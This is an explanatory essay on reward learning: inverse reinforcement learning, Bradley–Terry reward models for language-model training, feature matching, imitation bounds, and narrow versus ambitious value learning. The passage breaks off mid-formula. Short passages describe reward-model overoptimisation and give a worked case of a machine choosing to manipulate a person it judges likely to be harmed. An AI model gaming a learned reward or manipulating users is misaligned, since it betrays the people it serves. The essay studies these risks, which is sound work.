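# When a learned reward must match true human preferences and when it need not

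## What a learned reward is and what it is for

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do or choose. It represents what they want as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step or outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that how closely the inferred reward must match what a person really values depends on its purpose. If an engineer uses it to make a machine imitate someone, it is "not fundamentally important" that the reward correspond to the person's true intentions, provided it helps the machine imitate the person. If a researcher wants to know what the person is trying to achieve, the reward has to capture those intentions as faithfully as possible. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*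 (2022) already draws this distinction, presenting the two purposes as motivations for the field.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) inferred rewards for road segments from about 110 million recorded trips. One street in Nottingham has a gate that never closes, and drivers prefer the street to the long, narrow detour around it. The map wrongly listed the street as private property, so its use was heavily penalized, and the learning procedure compensated by giving the gated segment a large positive reward. That reward is wrong as a description of what drivers value, because they don't choose the street for its gate, but it works for recommending the route they prefer. The paper acknowledges more generally that some of its learned rewards will not reflect users' true preferences.

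In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can, and somebody has to supply the reward. This is easy for chess, where a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Nobody has a comparable formula for a clean table or a scrambled egg, two examples that Rawat and Rust (2026) repeat in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the subject in economics and computer science. Inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, instead works back from behaviour to a reward that would explain it.

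### One delivery round

Couriers often don't follow the fastest route planned by their employer's software. In *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023) note that expert drivers also look for good parking and avoid narrow or slow streets, and that planning software has trouble with this kind of knowledge.

The courier's state is her situation at a given moment, including where the van is, which parcels remain and what time it is. She takes an action, such as driving to a particular next stop. The environment dynamics are the probabilities that her actions lead to particular next states. For example, turning into the high street at half past eight might bring a one-in-three chance of a ten-minute jam. Her policy is the rule that determines what she does in each state, whether or not she could write it down.

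Her true reward is the reward function that describes what she values, if there is one. It might subtract 1 for every minute on the road and 5 for every bad parking spot, and add some amount for each parcel delivered. Nobody observes it directly, and the employer has only a log of her routes. The learned reward is a reward function inferred from that log, and it has to be used in place of the true one.

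Rewards arrive over time, so adding them up takes a convention. The usual one is discounting: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies three steps ahead counts as 7.29 now. If *R* is the reward function, a step that starts in state *s*, takes action *a* and ends in state *s*′ earns *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). If the successive steps of a route earn *r*<sub>0</sub>, *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the total for the whole route (its return) is

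$$G = r_0+\gamma\,r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots,$$

and the value *J*(π) of a policy π is the return it yields on average. From this comes the measure of failure that matters most in what follows. Regret is how much true reward a policy loses compared with the best one available:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi),$$

with *J* computed from the true reward. Suppose the best possible policy is worth 100 by the courier's own lights and hers is worth 92. Her regret is 8. If software optimises a learned reward and ends up with a policy worth 60 to her, its regret is 40, however splendid its score on the learned reward.

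### Reading demonstrations

The log of routes is a set of demonstrations, and the courier is the demonstrator. Getting from demonstrations to a reward takes an assumption about how people's values lead to their actions, which researchers call a behavioural model. One could assume that she always takes the best available action, but people make mistakes, and a single wrong turn would then rule out the reward she really has. A common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, under which she takes better actions more often, though not always:

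$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

Here *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the discounted reward she can expect if she takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts optimally from then on. The number β sets how reliably she picks the better option. If two streets have values of −10 and −12, she takes the better one 88% of the time when β = 1, 73% of the time when β = 0.5, and half the time when β = 0.

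Inference uses this formula in reverse to find rewards that would have made the recorded choices likely. Suppose one street takes two minutes longer than another, each minute lowers the reward by 1, and she still chooses the longer street on nine mornings out of ten. With β = 1, odds of nine to one require the longer street's total value to be higher by about 2.2, so it must have other advantages, perhaps parking, worth about 4.2 minutes to her. With β = 2, the same mornings imply advantages worth only about 3.1 minutes. The data are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the behavioural model.

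The meaning of the randomness is also open to dispute. Economists who estimate consumers' preferences use choice probabilities of the same form, but, as Rawat and Rust explain, they assume that the person always chooses what is best for her and that the analyst cannot see everything that makes it best. On this account, the courier takes an odd turn for a good reason that the analyst cannot see, rather than by mistake. The values in the economists' formula differ somewhat from *Q*\*, because they also count future unseen factors.

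Any such inference faces two difficulties. Several reward functions may fit even unlimited data equally well, which is called partial identifiability. The behavioural model may also be misspecified, meaning that its assumptions exclude the process that produced the data. This can happen when people have habits and cognitive biases, which *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes can pull their demonstrations away from their actual rewards.

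### Reading comparisons

Instead of watching people act, one can show them two things and ask which is better. The courier might look at two routes on a map and pick one. The standard way to interpret her answer is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If *R*(*A*) and *R*(*B*) are the scores of the two items, the probability that a person prefers *A* is

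$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp R(A)}{\exp R(A) + \exp R(B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(R(A) - R(B))\big)}.$$

With β set to 1, the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options gives each a 50% chance of being chosen when their scores are equal. An option that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 has a 95% chance. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions.

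Comparisons are the usual raw material for training language models on human preferences. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and people mark the better answer in each pair. A neural network, the reward model, then learns to give every answer a single score. Training adjusts it to make the marked choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula, which amounts to minimising

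$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l))\big)}$$

averaged over the pairs, where *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>w</sub>* the answer people preferred and *y<sub>l</sub>* the one they rejected.

The reward model then replaces the judge. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score highly. No human reads most of these answers. Developers commonly limit how far the language model drifts from the starting model by subtracting a penalty for drift from the score. They measure drift by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A fixed limit on this divergence is called a KL budget.

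### What people use it for

The simplest use of a learned reward is to reproduce behaviour. A policy can be trained to copy the demonstrator directly, without a reward, but copying is brittle. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A copied policy may have learned to turn right at a certain junction, which doesn't help at junctions the expert never visited, whereas a reward can favour roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs. The Google team used a reward for a more practical reason. A single reward for each stretch of road works for trips to any destination, while a policy needs separate instructions for every combination of place and destination.

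Success here means matching what people did in cases held back from training. In a 2021 public challenge, Amazon released real delivery routes and asked entrants to route new deliveries as an expert driver would. The method of Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues would have ranked second among the 48 models in the final round. Google used a stricter test, in which a route counted as correct only if it matched the driven route exactly. Its worldwide driving model was correct 49.6% of the time, compared with 42.8% for travel times with hand-tuned penalties.

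A learned reward can also guide action in a changed environment. If a bridge closes or the courier's firm swaps its vans for cargo bikes, her old routes no longer apply, but she presumably still dislikes bad parking. The reward succeeds if acting on it leads to low regret under the new dynamics. Economists have long estimated preferences to predict the effects of such changes. Denmark has had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little over the years, so past data offer little guide to the effect of a cut. As Rawat and Rust recount, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and then computed what would happen under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, bring in more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Agreement with past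 behaviour cannot settle whether such a forecast is right, because the forecast is about behaviour that has not happened yet.

A learned reward may also help a policy surpass the demonstrator. Drivers who leave the planned route may sacrifice fuel and delivery time, according to *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023), so the courier's habits may not be the best for her employer. They may not be the best by her own standards either. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) inferred the preferences of agents that acted suboptimally by those same preferences, and obtained policies that served the agents significantly better than the ones they had demonstrated. To surpass the demonstrator, a policy must earn more true reward than the demonstrator does. An exact-match test like Google's can't measure this, because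 it counts a route as an error even if the driver would have preferred it had she known of it.

Language-model training is the main example of a fourth use, in which the learned reward is a target for heavy optimisation. A courier's software might compare a few dozen routes and stop, but reinforcement learning changes the policy repeatedly to raise the learned reward, and reaches answers unlike any that people compared. Training succeeds if the true reward keeps rising along with the learned one. If the true reward falls while the learned one rises, the result is called overoptimisation. Because the learned reward rises in both cases, developers have to tell them apart by asking people to judge the new answers, or by using some other measure they trust more than the reward model.

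Finally, someone may want the learned reward itself, to find out what a person or an animal wants. One of Ng and Russell's two reasons for inferring rewards was to model human and animal learning; the other was to build agents that act successfully. The Danish study belongs partly here too, because "most citizens would be better off" is a claim about what people value as well as what they would do. This use doesn't require a policy, and success means that the learned reward agrees with the true one. Agreement has to be defined carefully, because two reward functions can be numerically close but favour very different things, and the reverse also happens. Skalse and Abate therefore compare reward functions using distance measures that bound the worst-case regret.

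The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that a recovered reward can help to equal or surpass the expert, to act under new conditions and to interpret the expert's behaviour. A reward that works for one of these uses may well fail for another, and people disagree about which uses require a match with the true reward. Some hold that a learned reward is good enough if it produces the right behaviour, however accurately it describes the person. Others, who want machines to do better than people, reply that only people's real values can distinguish an improvement from a mistake. Others accept a rough reward as long as nobody optimises it too hard. And some doubt that people have fixed preferences at all, in which case a learned reward would have nothing to match.

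## The view that reproducing behaviour is enough

Drivers got good directions past Google's gate in Nottingham even though its reward was false, but that might have been luck. Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for a large class of problems, a learned reward can be badly wrong and still leave the person worse off by no more than a small, known amount. They had highway driving in mind, where a driver weighs speed against safe distances, lane changes and much else. They wrote that they could drive competently but didn't believe they could specify a reward function for driving well.

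### Matching totals instead of weights

Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of a situation, each with a value from 0 to 1. The analyst knows the features but not the weights. Suppose the courier cares about good parking and quiet streets. If φ(*s*) lists how much of each she has in state *s*, and *w*\* lists her weights, her reward is *w*\* · φ(*s*).

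Instead of adding up these rewards to get her return, one can add up each feature first and apply the weights at the end. The discounted feature totals that a policy π yields on average are

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big], \qquad\text{so}\qquad J(\pi) = w^*\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

Two policies with the same totals are therefore equally good for her, whatever her weights. Now suppose that a learner's policy π̃ has totals within a distance ε of the courier's own totals, μ<sub>E</sub>. Then

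$$|J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi_E)| = |w^*\cdot(\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E)| \le \|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

The first inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, because a weighted sum of differences can't exceed the length of the weight vector times the length of the difference vector. The second holds for any weight vector of length at most 1, a limit that only sets the scale. The derivation doesn't use the learned weights.

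With γ = 0.9, each total lies between 0 and 10. Suppose the courier's totals are 6 for parking and 3 for quiet streets, and the learner's are 5.97 and 3.04, so the two pairs are 0.05 apart. If her true weights are 0.8 and 0.2, her policy is worth 5.4 to her and the learner's is worth 5.384. She loses only 0.016, even if the learner inferred weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the reverse of hers. For true weights of length 1, the largest possible loss is 0.05, which occurs when they are 0.6 and −0.8.

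Maximising wrongly inferred weights can still produce a bad policy. The best policy for the backwards weights might have totals of 3 and 8. It would score 7 on the learned reward, far above the courier's 3.6, but be worth only 4 to her. Matching her totals protects her, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses rewards only to reach that match.

The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy, say one with totals of 2 for parking and 2 for quiet streets, and computes the weights on which the courier beats that policy by the widest margin. Her totals are higher by 4 for parking and 1 for quiet streets, so the weights are in the ratio 4 to 1. Reinforcement learning finds the best policy for these weights, which overdoes the parking and has totals of 9 and 1. No mixture of the two policies comes closer to her totals than about 1.6, so the algorithm computes weights that separate her from both. These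 weights are in the ratio 1 to 7, mostly on quiet streets, and the best policy for them has totals of 3 and 8. A mixture of the three policies matches her totals exactly. At the start of each round, the software draws one of them, with probabilities of 21%, 53% and 26%, and follows it throughout. The learned weights shifted from mostly parking to mostly quiet streets, although the courier's own weights never changed.

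Abbeel and Ng say that their guarantee depends on matching the totals, "not on recovering the true underlying reward function". The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues still presents the result in these terms. Abbeel and Ng also proved that the algorithm stops after a limited number of iterations, and worked out how many demonstrations are enough when the expert's totals have to be estimated. Their figure is very conservative, at about 700,000 demonstrations for two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence.

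In practice they needed much less. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles in a driving simulator, some of them very bad, and the algorithm reproduced every style, judged by eye. In one style the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, hitting any that were in the way. The learned weights included a small positive reward for collisions, although the driver had not tried to hit cars or to avoid them. The learned policy nonetheless stayed in the middle lane throughout and collided about as often as the driver had (0.054 on the collision feature, against the driver's 0.060).

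### Rewards that show where the learner differs

Feature matching leaves something open, because many policies, and many mixtures of policies, can have the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed a way to choose among them in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Of all the probability distributions over routes that match the expert's totals, they take the one with maximum entropy, which favours no route over another beyond what the match requires. Each route ζ then has the probability

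$$P(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_\zeta)}{\sum_{\zeta'}\exp(\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'})},$$

where *f*<sub>ζ</sub> lists the route's feature counts and θ the learned weights. This resembles the Boltzmann formula but compares whole routes instead of single actions. If three equally good routes lead to a customer and two of them share their first turn, each gets a third of the probability. A Boltzmann choice at each junction would give the third route a half and the others a quarter each.

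The method adjusts the weights θ in the direction of the expert's average feature counts minus the learner's. For example, if taxi drivers cover more motorway miles than the learner does, the weight on motorway miles goes up. The adjustments stop when the averages match, and the learner then does as well as the drivers, whatever the drivers' actual weights are.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with 22 features of roads and turns. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route driven, compared with 72.4% for a model that minimised travel time. The learned values include a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which counts against routes made of many short roads. This penalty may stand in for delays at junctions, but it also depends on how the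 map divides up the streets, which taxi drivers need not care about.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why a learner should learn a reward at all if the aim is imitation. They replaced the list of features with the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. So a learner with the same occupancy measure as the expert has the same value under every reward function, with no assumption about features.

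Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning with no restriction on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning on the resulting reward, produces exactly this match. The reward in their proof is a set of Lagrange multipliers, the weights that an optimiser attaches to constraints. The constraints require the learner to take each action in each situation as often as the expert does, and a high reward marks an action that the learner takes too rarely.

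An exact match isn't practical with limited data, because the learner would have to avoid every situation missing from the recordings. Ho and Ermon therefore train a second neural network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's state–action pairs from the learner's. The learner earns reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The discriminator then trains again on the learner's new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. If the procedure succeeds completely, the discriminator can do no better than chance, and the reward is the same everywhere, so it contains no information about what the expert wants.

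The AI researcher Paul Christiano read Abbeel and Ng's earlier algorithm in much the same way. In his Arbital essay *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he prefers to call its reward a classifier, because it is used to distinguish the human from every strategy the learner has tried so far.

### Why not simply copy the actions?

Behavioural cloning drops the reward and trains a policy directly on the recorded actions. Its best-known weakness is that errors compound. Suppose a cloned policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps. After a mistake, it is in a situation the expert never encountered, so it has nothing to copy, and in the worst case it incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step. Its expected loss is then about 5, compared with 0.1 for a learner that recovered at once. The general bound is *T*²ε for a task of *T* steps and an error rate of ε, so doubling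 the length of the task can quadruple the loss. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) traces this bound to Ross and Bagnell's 2010 work.

A reward-based learner practises in the environment and makes its own mistakes. The discriminator marks the resulting situations as unlike the expert's, so the learner is rewarded for returning to situations more like them. In Ho and Ermon's test with a simulated humanoid, cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while their method equalled the expert with every dataset size they tried. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one easier task, Reacher.

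A second reason is that a reward may be simpler than the behaviour it produces. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) tested this in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* by shrinking the reward and policy networks in a simulated walking task. Halving the width of the reward network lowered the score only from 4,170 to 4,110. Cutting the policy network to a quarter of its width lowered it to 705.

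### What recent theory guarantees

Li and colleagues judge a learner by the reward function that shows it in the worst light. Out of a whole class of candidate rewards, they take the one on which the learner falls furthest short of the expert, and require even that shortfall to be small:

$$\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big[J_r(\pi_E) - J_r(\pi)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

If the class contains the true reward, the learner is safe even if nobody knows which reward that is. This is Abbeel and Ng's argument with an arbitrary class in place of weighted sums. It now depends on the assumption that the class contains the true reward, as it previously depended on the feature list.

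For reward-based learning, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. For cloning, it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, and there may be far more policies than rewards. But cloning has the advantage when the expert follows a simple fixed rule in a highly random environment. For example, a learner that clones a courier only has to learn which turn to take at each corner, while a reward-based learner has to match how often each situation comes up, which is hard to estimate from a few mornings of random traffic.

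With 64 demonstrations on the humanoid task, Li and colleagues' new method scored 5,816, close to the expert's 5,885, while cloning scored 343. Ho and Ermon's method scored only 1,614, although it had equalled the expert in their own test. Ho and Ermon had warned that it needs a lot of practice in the environment, which may partly explain the difference, but results like these clearly depend a good deal on the set-up.

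Cloning also does better in theory than the *T*² bound suggests. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, describe a 2024 result by Dylan Foster and colleagues. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the error of a policy cloned from *N* demonstrations falls in proportion to 1/*N*, without any practice. If the expert's choices vary, the error in the worst case falls in proportion to 1/√*N*, so halving it takes four times the data instead of twice. Zhou and colleagues also get the faster rate for variable experts, but for a modified objective that penalises large rewards and departures from a reference policy. They caution that the rate doesn't carry over directly to the plain difference in performance.

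None of these guarantees concerns the accuracy of the reward. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) measure imitation by how closely the learner's sequences of states and actions resemble the expert's. They measure the error in the reward's parameters separately, as an optional further question.

### Language models as apprentices

Before any training on comparisons, developers usually train a language model on example answers written by people or by other models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that this is apprenticeship learning, where the aim is to answer as well as the demonstrator, but not necessarily in the same way. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach, wording and punctuation, and the model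 needs to produce only one of them.

The usual training method is a form of cloning, because it makes the demonstrator's exact text as probable as possible. Joshi and colleagues show that this can fail even when the standard of correctness is simple. In their smallest example, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one candidate standard only 0 is correct, and under the other both are. The demonstrator always answers 0, which is correct under both standards. A model that maximises the probability of the demonstrations will answer 0 to the questions it has seen, but it could still answer 1 to a new question, which is wrong if the stricter standard is the true one. This is a worst case, and a model with any leaning towards simple patterns would answer 0 to new questions too.

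Their alternative gives each candidate standard a weight and chooses the answer by weighted vote. After each demonstration, it discards the candidates that reject the demonstrated answer and doubles the weight of those that accept it but reject the model's own answer. If the demonstrator is always correct, the total weight never rises, while the true standard's weight doubles every time the model makes a mistake. With a million candidates, the model can therefore make at most 19 mistakes, however many questions follow. It can stop making mistakes while many candidates remain and, as Joshi and colleagues stress, without ever identifying which of its answers were wrong.

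### Narrow value learning

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, also on Arbital, Christiano considers how far the same attitude could extend to an assistant that helps somebody run her life, a task without the clear boundaries of walking or answering exam questions. A narrow value learner, in his sense, learns the subgoals a person is pursuing, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody, or fixing one bug without creating others. It may correct errors that she would recognise as errors, but it doesn't pursue very different short-term goals on the theory that they serve her deeper values better. An ambitious learner would try to work out what she ultimately wants.

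Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, defines narrow value learning differently, as whatever produces the behaviour people want in some limited domain, with no guarantee about unfamiliar situations. Pure imitation counts, even if the system represents no preferences. So does learning from people's judgements of behaviour, which can lead to better performance than theirs, since people can recognise a good performance that they couldn't give. The definitions may cover much the same systems in practice, because a machine that copies complicated behaviour well probably has to learn the subgoals behind it.

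Christiano offers three arguments that narrow learning can achieve more than it seems to. First, people have fairly clear instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, understanding their situation and staying in control of their AI systems. A capable machine could pursue these with all its ingenuity and leave questions about ultimate goals to its users. Second, a machine that understands what somebody is trying to do while she deliberates could help her avoid mistakes and so reach better conclusions about her own values. Third, people with AI assistants can carry out far more sophisticated plans than people alone, so help with short-term goals might be all they need. He also argues that a machine that imitates a demonstrator is no longer limited to human level if the demonstrator uses AI tools.

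The first argument still requires the machine to have a robust concept of "meaningful control", as Christiano acknowledges. A system that acquires resources while misunderstanding who controls them would be dangerous even if it scheduled appointments well. So the argument greatly reduces what has to match true human preferences but doesn't eliminate it. Christiano says it is unclear whether anything short of the ambitious approach can solve the problem people ultimately care about, and that the relationship between the narrow and ambitious approaches is poorly understood. He does expect effective narrow learning to make even superintelligent systems significantly simpler to control.

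### Where the guarantee runs out

Abbeel and Ng's bound depends on the feature list. They show that performance declines gradually if the true reward includes something the list leaves out, but small discrepancies add up over a route. Suppose the courier also minds barking dogs, by up to 0.05 a step, and dogs are not on the list. With γ = 0.9, the learner could lose a further 0.5, ten times the 0.05 loss that the feature match allowed. In Ho and Ermon's simulation of a four-legged walker, two methods that relied on weighted sums of fixed features did consistently worse than random actions.

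The demonstrator may also act on information that the log leaves out. For example, the courier hears on the radio that a bridge is jammed and takes another route. A learner without the radio sees detours only on some mornings, and may detour as often as the courier does but on the wrong mornings. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that both cloning and inverse reinforcement learning, with what it calls a surrogate reward, can reach the expert's performance under common assumptions, but such hidden influences can break those assumptions.

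The learner also has to be able to match the expert. Christiano imagines a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the machine can't learn how. The classifier may learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human. The machine then keeps trying to collect stars and scores very few points, though it could have scored as many as the human by other means. A false reward is harmless once the machine fully matches the human, but here the false reward keeps the machine from getting close.

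The bound also compares two policies in a single environment. If the streets change, the software may be unable to match the courier's old totals. It would then have to rely on the learned weights, whose errors were harmless only as long as matching the totals was enough.

Finally, the bound keeps the learner within ε of the expert, so the learner can't do much worse than the expert or much better. Christiano notes that the method will reproduce every quirk of the demonstration that the features can measure. In the courier's case, the mixture that matched her is worth 5.4 by her true weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but one of its three ingredients, the policy that overdoes the parking, is worth 7.4. The algorithm found that policy but mixed it with two that she values less. If her weights were reversed, the best of the three would be the one that favours quiet streets. Abbeel and Ng suggest that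 a designer could inspect the policies and pick a good one by hand, which works if the designer knows what the courier values.

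## The view that surpassing people requires their real values

Software that is supposed to improve on the courier's routes has to decide which of her choices to keep. On nine mornings out of ten, she takes a street that is two minutes slower than the alternative. The street may have advantages worth about 4.2 minutes to her, as Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 implies. Or she may have learned the route as a trainee and still follow it nine times in ten out of habit, though she would be glad to save the two minutes. Both explanations fit the log equally well, and software that only imitates her does not have to choose between them. But moving her to the faster street would leave her the equivalent of 2.2 minutes a morning worse off if she values the slower one, and two minutes better off if she takes it only out of habit.

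Christiano isolates this problem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* by assuming unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The remaining task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thinks researchers have made very little headway on it, and that it would be hard even if the person were making simple decisions in a toy universe.

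A machine that acts on a perfectly accurate model of a person will do exactly as well as she does, because the model reproduces her mistakes along with everything else. Greater accuracy normally makes a machine learning model better, but outperforming her also requires a way to identify which parts of her behaviour to discard. This has to come from an error model, the part of a behavioural model that describes how people fall short of their aims. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair", because deciding what counts as a mistake also determines what counts as a value.

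Researchers can't use accuracy to choose the right error model, since the two accounts of the courier are equally accurate. They can write a model by hand, but the existing ones are very simple, such as noise in the recordings or random choice with a bias towards better actions. Human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped, and Christiano doubts that describing human imperfections would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely. Asking what the brain is optimising doesn't help either, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what researchers want to learn.

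Researchers call the larger aim ambitious value learning. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah describes it as inferring from behaviour a utility function (a score for outcomes, used as the reward) that is safe to maximise. The most extreme version Christiano describes, on Arbital, is a system that could keep pursuing a person's goals after her death. It would need her views on matters she may never have settled, such as population ethics and which kinds of creature to care about. Narrow value learning avoids these questions by helping with the subgoals people already have. Shah gives an economic reason for going further: if safe methods only match human performance, people will probably turn to unsafe methods that exceed it.

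### Accurate predictions and bad advice

The AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans argue that predicting people's actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning their values. It isn't necessary because, for example, a tutor can know that a student wants to pass an exam without being able to predict which evenings she will study.

The theory that best predicts a person's behavior can still be wrong about her values. Someone might do boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that she enjoys boring work would be right about 99 of the 100 days. A theory that includes her goal could be right about all 100, but with a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal, it might be right about only 98. An algorithm that selects for accuracy would then choose the false theory. Longer plans make this problem worse because the theories disagree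 on a smaller share of the days.

Suppose that each dull day is worth −1 to her and the goal is worth 200, so her plan, with its 99 dull days, is worth 200 − 99 = 101. On the first morning, a short cut opens that reaches the goal after one dull day and is worth 199. An assistant that assumes she enjoys dull work, at +1 a day, scores the original plan at 99 and the short cut at 1. It advises her to ignore the short cut, and her regret is 98.

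Steinhardt and Evans consider it a reasonable but not decisive objection that the true theory should better predict finer details, such as which chapters she studies and which she skips. Language models that treat text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on the tree structure of sentences, though linguistic theory suggested the opposite. The analogy is loose, but it gives some reason to doubt that a truer account of a mechanism will always predict better.

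Researchers can expose the false theory in the dull-work example by observing the person when a short cut is available, because the theory then makes a false prediction. Steinhardt and Evans's other example has no such test. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. The theory that he values smoking correctly predicts what he does across a wide range of situations, including hypothetical ones. But he may smoke without valuing it, perhaps because he is in denial about the health risks or thinks he would go back to smoking whatever happened. One might therefore expect an assistant not to offer him cigarettes at random moments. This wouldn't be paternalism, because the assistant would be following Bob's own values.

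Bayes' rule makes it clear why more data does not help. For any data *D*,

$$\frac{P(\text{values it}\mid D)}{P(\text{addicted}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid \text{values it})}{P(D\mid \text{addicted})}\times\frac{P(\text{values it})}{P(\text{addicted})}.$$

If the two theories predict the same behaviour in every situation, the first fraction on the right is always 1, so an observer who starts at even odds will still be at even odds after watching Bob smoke for forty years.

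Most real smokers give more clues about their values than Bob does. They buy nicotine patches, or throw a packet away and buy another the next morning. But these clues are evidence that they don't value smoking only if the observer assumes that throwing the packet away expressed a value and buying the next one expressed the addiction, rather than the reverse. People make this judgement easily, from experience of addiction and insight into one another. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone can easily turn that insight into formal assumptions.

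### Three ways to split one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the difficulty as a theorem. They divide a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her skill, bias and carelessness. Her policy π is what she would do in every situation, and a pair fits it if *p*(*R*) = π. They assume the analyst already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing.

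The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose the courier takes a lane on dry mornings and the main road on wet ones. Here are three splits of that policy, each with the advice it implies.

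| Split | Planner | Reward | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for the lane when dry and the main road when wet, otherwise 0 | Change nothing |
| Indifferent | Follows this policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Any route will do |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for the lane when dry and the main road when wet, otherwise 0 | Always do the opposite |

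Another possible split is that she likes the lane in all weathers but overestimates how often it floods, in which case she should take it every morning. All four splits produce the same choices, so we can't tell them apart from any record of her driving. This ambiguity is worse than the kind that arises with a perfectly rational person, which an analyst can reduce by watching that person in many environments.

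Choosing the wrong split can lead to very high regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy a helper follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible. For a single choice between two streets, with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A helper that knows nothing can toss a coin, but if one street is worth 1 and the other −1, its expected regret is still 1.

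A machine that can influence people also changes the behaviour it is trying to interpret. Someone who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement may now want it, or the advertisement may have overridden her judgement. Suppose a machine assigns a 10% probability to her values becoming whatever the advertisement instils, and 90% to their staying the same. Leaving her alone is worth 50 in either case. Instilling a taste that is very easy to satisfy is worth 100 if her values change and 45 if they don't, for an expected value of 50.5. The machine therefore manipulates her, despite assigning a 90% probability to this making her worse off.

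### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When many theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Any split that fits contains the policy, because one only has to apply the planner to the reward. And each split in the table needs only the policy and a few standard lines of code. So for any split (*p*, *R*) that fits,

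$$K(\text{table split}) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p,R) + c_2,$$

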